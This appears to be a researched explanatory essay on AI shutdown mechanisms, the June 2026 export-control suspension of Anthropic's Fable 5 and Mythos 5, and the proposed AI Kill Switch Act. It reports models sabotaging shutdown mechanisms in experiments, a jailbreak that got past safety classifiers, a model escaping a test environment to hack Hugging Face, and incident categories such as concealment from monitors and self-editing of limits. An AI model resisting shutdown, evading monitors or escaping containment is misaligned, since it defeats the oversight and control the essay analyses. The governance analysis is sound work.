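# Kill switches, compute throttling and shared control as ways to govern advanced AI

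## What it means to switch off an AI system

A kill switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any means by which an authorised party can make the system stop running on command. A company can close a customer's account, a cloud provider can take back the computers it rents out, and an engineer can cut the power to a building. Researchers have also proposed chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Most people who want such powers fear one of two dangers. Someone may use a capable system to do great harm, for instance in a cyberattack. Or the system may pursue aims its developer or operator did not intend and be hard for them to stop, which the field calls loss of control.

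*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, lists off-switches as a topic and identifies building and integrating reliable ones as the main difficulty. European Union law already requires a "stop" button or something similar in high-risk AI systems, and Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown". In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) thinks this vocabulary is misleading because it makes stopping look like a purely technical matter and a single act that takes a machine from running to not running. The infrastructure behind a large model makes it fairly clear why one act is seldom enough to stop it.

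### Where a large model exists

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which the developer sets through training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power ("compute") can run it. Running a model to get outputs is called inference, and for a large model it requires AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic such models need.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a 2025 account of some software faults, describes how the company runs its Claude models. The models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits each of them across tens of chips or more, using three families of chip from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. A running model is therefore many copies of one file, each loaded onto a group of chips. Customers reach some copies through Anthropic's own interface and others through the cloud services of Amazon and Google.

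The same document shows that a change may not reach all the copies at once. Anthropic deployed a repair for one fault on 4 September. The rollout was complete on the company's own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September, but was still under way on Amazon's when the company wrote its account. A shutdown would also have to reach each of these platforms separately, but it wouldn't need the testing that a repair does, so the twelve days are not an estimate of how long it would take.

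Many AI systems are now agents, meaning a model plus a program that acts on the model's output. For example, a grocery wholesaler might use an agent to reorder stock. The program sends the day's stock figures to the model, the model returns a proposed order, such as "order 400 cases of milk", and the program places it using its password for the supplier's website. The model's output alone doesn't order anything. Perez emphasizes this division between model and program because the program is conventional software, which someone can stop by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

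Telling the model to stop is a much weaker control. Perez cites an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs. Most models became more likely to resist when the experimenters moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above a user's. These set-ups were artificial, and the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic situations. Even that rate would be far too high for a safety device, which is a good reason to put the switch where the model cannot reach it.

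### The layers at which someone can stop it

Several parties have a hand on the wholesaler's agent, and each can stop something different.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | What stops | What else stops with it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's account | The model's developer | The wholesaler's requests to the model | Anything else the wholesaler does through that account | The model, for everyone else; the wholesaler's program, which can call a rival's model |
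| One model's service | The developer | All answers from that model | The work of every customer who depends on it | The weights; the developer's other models; customers' programs |
| The developer's cloud account | The cloud company | Everything the developer runs with that company | Other models, websites and research on the same account | Copies at other cloud companies or on the developer's own machines |
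| The chip | The data-centre operator; in some proposals, the chip maker or a regulator | All work on the affected chips | Unrelated work that shares those chips | Copies on other chips; the weights in storage |
| The building's power or network | The operator, the electricity utility or the network company | With power, every machine inside; with the network, all contact with the outside | Every other tenant's work | Copies in other buildings; if only the network goes, whatever is still computing inside |

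The higher the level at which an AI system is switched off, the harder the stop is to evade, and the more bystanders lose service. Most disputes about where to put a switch involve this trade-off.

The wholesaler, as the customer, can also halt the program. Perez counts six places where someone can halt an agent, including the tools it uses and the server it runs on. Either measure can fail. If the wholesaler blocks one supplier's website, the program may retry or find another supplier. If the wholesaler shuts down the program's server, somebody can start the program on a different one.

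Switching off an agent at any layer does not undo what it has already done. The supplier still has the order for milk, and the emails the agent sent, the payments it made and the records it altered all remain. A sudden power cut may make matters worse, because it can corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct events.

The table also applies only if the developer keeps the weights private. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run at home without an account that the developer could close. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that such a machine has no network supervisor, so there is no shared place from which to monitor it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down an AI system that exists only in data centres,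 but they are unsure whether shutting down one that has spread across personal computers is feasible. In both cases, somebody first has to find out which hardware the system is running on.

### Shutdown, suspension, throttling and compute revocation

People use "switching off" for at least four different measures. Suppose the wholesaler's agent starts ordering ten times the stock the shops can sell, and the developer suspects an intruder has tampered with the agent's instructions.

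The developer could start by throttling the agent, which means slowing it without stopping it, perhaps by cutting the account from 600 requests an hour to 20. The agent would still place bad orders, but slowly enough for an employee to read each one first. A cloud company can also throttle by giving the developer fewer chips, but then all of the developer's customers may wait longer for their answers.

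Suspension withdraws access temporarily. The wholesaler's program gets an error message instead of an answer, while the model stays loaded and keeps serving other customers. Restoring access takes little more than changing a setting. A developer can also suspend all customers at once, which looks to them just like a shutdown.

In an actual shutdown, the running copies of the model stop. Engineers remove the weights from the chips, users can no longer get answers, and restoring the model requires loading and starting it again. The weights are still stored in a file, and deleting them would be a separate and far more drastic step.

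In compute revocation, a cloud company, data-centre owner or chip controller withdraws permission to use the computing power it supplies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the cloud version as deployable today, since providers already suspend accounts and restrict access to chips. But a customer can move to a provider in a laxer jurisdiction or buy its own machines. Large developers also have several suppliers. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Anthropic has deliberately spread its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, so if one supplier pulled out, the rest would keep running. A supplier's power to pull out can come from an ordinary contract. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports that SpaceX's prospectus records a cloud agreement at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029,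 which either side can cancel.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists stopping inference, ending or suspending access, and shutting a system down as separate capabilities, and treats throttling as one of several graduated measures. Companies already use a similar scale. In his survey of four large vendors, Ansari found that Anthropic's usage policy ranges from throttling a customer's access to suspending it to terminating it. Vendors also retire old versions of their models on a published timetable, which ends the service but gives customers time to prepare.

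A stop can also be abrupt or orderly. Perez notes that standards for industrial machinery distinguish cutting power immediately from winding down in a controlled way before cutting it. In a chemical plant, a sudden halt can be lethal because it may release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps in check. A sudden halt might leave the wholesaler with an order that it has paid for but not addressed. An orderly stop would complete or cancel each pending job first. It would also give a misbehaving agent more time to act, so the better choice depends on whether the interruption or the agent is the greater danger.

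### Stop signals and dead man's switches

Most of these measures work only if somebody acts and the command gets through. A dead man's switch instead stops the system unless permission to continue is renewed. The name refers to the handle that a train driver has to hold down, which applies the brakes if the driver collapses.

An AI system that runs until it receives a stop signal will keep running if communication fails, so an attacker, or the system itself, can defeat the switch by blocking the signal. A dead man's switch prevents this by halting the system unless its permission to run is regularly renewed. However, an accidental loss of communication can then halt the system, and an attacker can shut it down by blocking the renewals.

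The length of each permission determines both how long a system can run through an accidental outage and how long it takes to stop in an emergency. Suppose a permission lasts 24 hours and the system collects a new one every hour. If the connection fails, engineers have about a day to repair it before the system stops. But if the authority decides to halt the system by withholding renewal, the system also runs for about another day. Ten-minute permissions make the emergency stop quick, but then an eleven-minute fault at the issuing office halts everything that depends on it.

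Designers of process plants often arrange for a loss of power or signal to drive the process towards a defined safe state. Whether "off" is a safe state for an AI system depends on who is relying on it at the time. A wholesaler can phone its suppliers for a day, but a hospital may find it harder to manage without the system. The most developed proposals for AI would build a dead man's switch into the chip, which would stop working unless it periodically received a licence, a signed message that lets it do a set amount of further work. Perez regards this as only a partial answer, because its effectiveness depends on who decides whether to renew the licence and what evidence they see. An authority that renews every licence automatically has little control over the chips.

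### How a machine can tell who sent the order

Anyone who can fake a stop command can also use it to do harm. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

The standard way to guard against forged orders is a digital signature. The person entitled to give orders has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that they give to everyone. Software combines the private key with the text of the order to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the text. If someone changes even one character of the order, the check fails, and in practice nobody can work out the private key from the public one. A machine therefore needs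 only the public key to recognise a genuine order, and a thief who copied that key could not use it to forge one.

A designer still has to prevent two attacks. An eavesdropper could record a genuine "continue" message and resend it later, so each message needs a date, or a random number that the machine has just chosen and will accept only once. An owner who wants to escape control could also replace the public key with their own. To prevent this, in one of the chip designs that Ansari reviews, the manufacturer fixes the public key in permanent memory on the chip.

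A valid signature shows only that someone used the right key on this exact message. Someone may have stolen the key or coerced its holder, or the holder may have lacked good reasons for signing. Some proposals therefore require a quorum, meaning that at least *m* of *n* named parties must sign.

### Six questions about any switch

Perez analyses stopping powers by asking what someone can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do so, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. These questions, along with others about speed, review and recovery, can help compare arrangements.

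- Who decides? It may be an engineer on duty, a company's management, a minister, a court or a quorum. The person with the legal power is often not the one with access to the controls.
- On what evidence? Usually the firm that runs the system holds most of it, and Perez finds that AI rules often leave that firm to judge whether it has crossed the threshold for a stop.
- What stops? The answer should name the layer, the bystanders who lose service, and whatever carries on regardless.
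- How quickly? The clock runs from the decision until the last copy halts, including any permission that has yet to expire.
- Who reviews it? A mistaken stop does damage too, and the wholesaler with empty shelves may want a hearing before the order takes effect, or at least soon after.
- How is it undone? Someone has to decide that the danger has passed. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

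## The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the U.S. government used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. This was the first time it had done so, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

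### From launch to shutdown and back

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Then on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which doesn't give their names or findings.

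The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1pm Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The source also told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

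Anthropic missed the deadline for taking the models down. It received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21pm, and users had lost access by about 10pm.

After talks in Washington, Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5 on 26 June in a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. Approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff could use the model again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of approved organisations at more than 100, made up of U.S. companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline until Anthropic restored access on 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls.

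Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July, after being available for three days. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) gives the same count. Press accounts often say the models were gone for two weeks, which is about right for the organisations on the Mythos list. The shutdown took less than five hours from the arrival of the letter, so nearly all of the 19 days were spent deciding whether and how to undo it.

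### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans too

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model anywhere or transferring it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off, and an American citizen in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 that night.

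Anthropic could not reliably tell who counted as a foreign person. Export rules define the term by legal status, roughly as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. If two Canadian engineers worked in the same Seattle office, one with a green card and the other on a temporary work visa, the order would cover only the one on the visa. An AI company may see a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these would show which engineer had the green card. Blocking a country is much easier, and Anthropic already prohibited use from within China.

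The letter also took effect immediately and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could have tried to keep serving only Americans, but each user it wrongly identified as American might have been a violation. It therefore stopped serving both models to everyone, while its other models kept running.

The order applied to a class of people, but Anthropic could only restrict accounts, locations and whole models. When a provider can't identify exactly whom an order covers, and the penalties for giving the wrong person access are severe, it is sensible for the provider to block more people than the order requires. The 26 June letter was easier to carry out because it named organisations and cleared their foreign employees too, so nobody had to check passports. If the first letter had done the same, many of the cyber defenders who lost Mythos 5 for two weeks might have kept it.

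Developers could also narrow the gap. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises them to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, such controls would require an enormous amount of identity checking, which customers may not welcome.

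### What the bypass showed

The letter gave only a partial reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. But the letter didn't say what those users might do with them, or what evidence pointed to those users.

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said publicly that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Nolan also relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it. It is unclear how officials came to suspect this, and Anthropic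 says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

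Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic has the much stronger argument about what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, and the government has published nothing to rebut it. But a defender of the order could reasonably reply that what matters is how much a gap in the model's safeguards could expose. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using hacking skills that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release, so a gap in them exposes much more than a gap in a weaker model's safeguards. An administration official made roughly this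 distinction to Axios, saying that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

So the dispute depends on how much a small failure reveals about the chance of a large one. Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be made immune to jailbreaks. But it argues that this jailbreak reached only into a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The government has not shown any evidence that the Amazon technique could lead to one.

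Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing body. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. The two statements could both be true, since CAISI may have worried about the underlying model rather than its safeguards, or changed its mind after more testing, but it is hard to know without a published evaluation.

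The jailbreak probably wasn't the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by *The Washington Post* that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

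Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as vindication, while Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel later ruled for the Pentagon. That ruling did not concern the export order.

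### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive civilian technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

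The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, which allowed lawyers to check its legal basis. The most thorough analysis, the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, identifies two provisions behind the order. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That regulation is an odd basis for the order, which also covered hospitals in Britain.

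The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets out for using it. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review. He said none was required because an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from other departments.

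A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the regulations, releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Giving a foreign employee the model's weights would probably qualify, since the weights are the technology itself, but a customer receives only answers from Anthropic's servers.

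The Harvard essay casts doubt on whether such an exchange is a release. In 2016 the export-control bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that in January the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would hardly have needed the bill if existing law already covered them.

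The government has at least two possible answers. One is to point to distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's replies to a huge number of questions, so that access gradually gives away some of the technology. The Harvard essay responds by analogy that programmers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs.

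Or the government could argue that the model's answers are themselves exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this definition arguably covers some of what a model produces. But the argument would justify blocking only dangerous answers, not harmless ones such as help with a spreadsheet. To justify blocking everything, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the two, which returns to the disagreement about the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter also imposed the licence requirement on the models and didn't mention their outputs.

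The law seems to be a reasonably good fit for foreign employees who handle the weights but a poor fit for ordinary customers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, called the legal framework "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told *Fortune* that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". There may also be a free-speech problem, because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

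### How Anthropic got its models back

The regulation cited in Lutnick's letter requires only an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence, not proof that anyone has done harm. The letter set no test that Anthropic could meet to get the order lifted. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but to the same department that had imposed the requirement. The four House members asked what criteria would govern a reversal and who would decide, and requested answers by 26 June.

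One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion is an American company whose developers work in Canada. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion called the harm "existential", because a small company that loses the best tools for a few weeks may never catch up. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week after the suit.

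Anthropic got its models back online by negotiating. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

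Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic in more general terms: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter, report that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

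### A power without rules

Rozenshtein's main criticism is that the government can now switch off a leading AI model without any agreed standard for when it should, though he does not say it should lack that power. Only days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that independent assessment finds unacceptably risky, provided there were protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to provide those protections by setting meaningful standards and a defined process. The AI Kill Switch Act is one attempt to legislate on shutdowns.

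The best defence of the order comes from Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, who calls the government's case persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials think a dangerous capability is leaking abroad, the cautious course is to stop it first and settle the technical merits afterwards. This makes sense, since nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But it depends on someone settling the merits afterwards, and nobody independent did. The same department issued the order, judged the repair and decided when to lift the order.

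The Atlantic Council's proposals would keep the emergency power and add the missing second stage. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Fable 5 returned in 19 days, so this limit would not have brought it back sooner, but it would have prevented the government from holding out indefinitely for better terms. It is doubtful that the June order would have met the harm requirement, because nobody has publicly shown any harm from the jailbreak.

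This power also affects companies that never receive a letter. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government and expressly stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow that scheme. By then, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Fear of a shutdown may make developers more careful but also less candid. Amazon's report to Anthropic about a flaw became the grounds for an order, so the next company to find one might keep it quiet.

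### What foreign customers learned

Customers abroad cared less about the reasons for the order than about Washington's power to give it. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure that they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a "wake-up call". The British member of Parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Foreign buyers of American AI chips similarly fear that someone could disable their hardware remotely.

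Most of these are remarks politicians made in the first days of the shutdown, and some of those politicians already wanted more homegrown AI. The remarks don't show that customers left. Still, the way access returned can't have reassured them. The organisations that Lutnick cleared on 26 June were American, and when Anthropic announced the end of the controls four days later, it was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. An ally that had used the model to find security flaws in its own networks had to wait longer than an American company doing the same work.

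Spencer Fane's advice to business customers applies equally to foreign ones. Contracts usually provide for brief technical outages and for permanent termination, but not for a government-ordered suspension of several weeks. The firm suggests that customers negotiate a right to prompt notice and lower fees during such a suspension, and that they consider requiring vendors whose products depend on a single model to show that they can switch to another.

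## The American AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, six weeks after the order against Fable 5, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The sponsors complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June.

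That announcement and much of the press coverage describe a wider power than the bill would create. The bill's wording is also looser than the summaries in some places.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill places duties on a "covered entity" that runs "covered technology". An AI system is covered technology if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is a covered entity only if it meets all of these conditions:

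- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the technology to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, expects these tests to cover model developers and the companies that build the first layer of products on their models. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Bhargava says the revenue test should reassure ordinary businesses that only use a model. The grocery wholesaler with its ordering agent, for example, would have no duties under the act.

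The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering factors that include the burden on small businesses, national security and how developers make their weights available. The bill sets no limit on how far an update can go, so an administration could widen or narrow the law considerably without a new act of Congress.

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a runaway agent is. This seems right, and the price test also weakens as cloud prices fall. If they halve, a developer can use twice as much computing power before its system reaches $100 million.

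The revenue test is also unclear when applied to new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" in the revenue test means the individual model, Fable 5 would not have made Anthropic a covered entity until 2027 at the earliest, by which time a newer model might have replaced it. The drafters presumably meant a company's combined revenue from all its covered models, and the Secretary could settle the point by rule.

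### What a company would have to be able to do

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. Within 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain four capabilities:

- to stop inference;
- to terminate users' access;
- to suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
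- to shut the system down.

Throttling is not on the list, although the sponsors' announcement names it first among the abilities that developers would have to maintain. In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives received, throttling is part of a graduated framework of measures, matched to the severity of the risk, that the Secretary must consider but need not require. Other measures include disabling one of a model's capabilities and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

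The Secretary may order any action "proportionate" to an incident, which could include slowing a model down. But a company that was never required to build a throttle might only be able to stop the model completely, which would defeat the purpose of a proportionate order.

The bill also does not require a company to rehearse a shutdown. The only inspection it requires comes after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. CISA would have up to 180 days after enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so they could appear as much as three months after the compulsory rule.

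Another clause excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The clause could cover a kill switch that fails when the Secretary orders its use, not only the minor paperwork errors that most laws forgive. The company could then avoid a fine by repairing the switch within the 30 days, though the emergency would probably be over by then.

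### What counts as an incident

The Secretary's power to give orders depends on a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
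- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples in the bill include altering safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the kind of incident involving deaths or economic damage has a minimum level of harm. Suppose the wholesaler's agent may spend up to $5,000 without approval, and it edits its own settings to raise the limit so it can finish the weekly order. It has altered an operational rule without permission, so this is arguably a loss-of-control scenario, even if the shops needed everything it bought. If the model's developer is a covered company, it would have 15 days from learning of the incident to report it. Developers might send CISA a great many reports of this kind, while the report of a serious incident could lawfully arrive 15 days after the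 developer learned of it.

The bill is much stricter about timing, since the Secretary can act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The sponsors' announcement instead describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a *Politico* story reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous". MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that backs the bill, correctly says that the order follows the incident.

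Lieu has made the same mistake about the bill. In a CNBC interview reported in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said the government needs to be able to shut down a finished model if it turns out that it "might have" a catastrophic risk. Under the text, the Secretary cannot act against a model that merely might do something terrible. The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the graduated framework that the Secretary must consider when writing the rule for companies.

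A Secretary who feared a disaster might get around this by finding some earlier act of concealment and basing an order on it, because the bar for an incident is so low. But the order has to be proportionate to the incident, so a court might reject a complete shutdown based on a trivial one. The bill is therefore least useful to the government against a model with alarming abilities and no past incidents, which is roughly how officials saw Fable 5.

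### Internal models, open weights and escapes from a test

The bill may not cover a developer's most capable model if the developer uses it only to write its own code and run its own experiments. A company that had never sold anything would fall outside the bill, however powerful its model. If the company sells other models, coverage of the internal one depends on how the definitions are read. The bill requires a covered entity to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology doesn't mention customers. On one reading, then, a company that qualifies through its public models must be able to stop its internal ones too. But the tests for a covered entity all refer to "such technology", which might mean that the same system has to be both on sale and earning the money. The broader reading fits the bill's purpose better, since a model can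 escape from a laboratory before anyone has sold access to it.

Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, but the text contains no such exemption. A developer that only posts weights for download would probably be exempt, because it doesn't operate a service. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers could meet every test for coverage, even if somebody else developed the model. It could then stop the copies on its own servers, but not the ones that other people had downloaded. If the Secretary's rule required the ability to shut down every copy, it would effectively ban covered companies from releasing their weights. Lieu plainly doesn't intend that, and an explicit exemption for downloaded copies would remove the doubt.

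The most awkward case is an escape during a safety test. All four kinds of incident exclude whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour under controlled conditions. The exclusion makes sense because testers try to get models to resist shutdown or hide their abilities, and companies would have a reason to test less if every success counted as an incident.

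But the incident that supporters cite most often happened during cybersecurity evaluations, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company used only internally was mainly responsible. The case therefore raises doubts about two of the bill's definitions. The *CyberScoop* article concludes that the bill does not cover the scenarios that prompted it.

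That conclusion is a little too strong. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. A government lawyer could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the models left that environment. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion once a model affects a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

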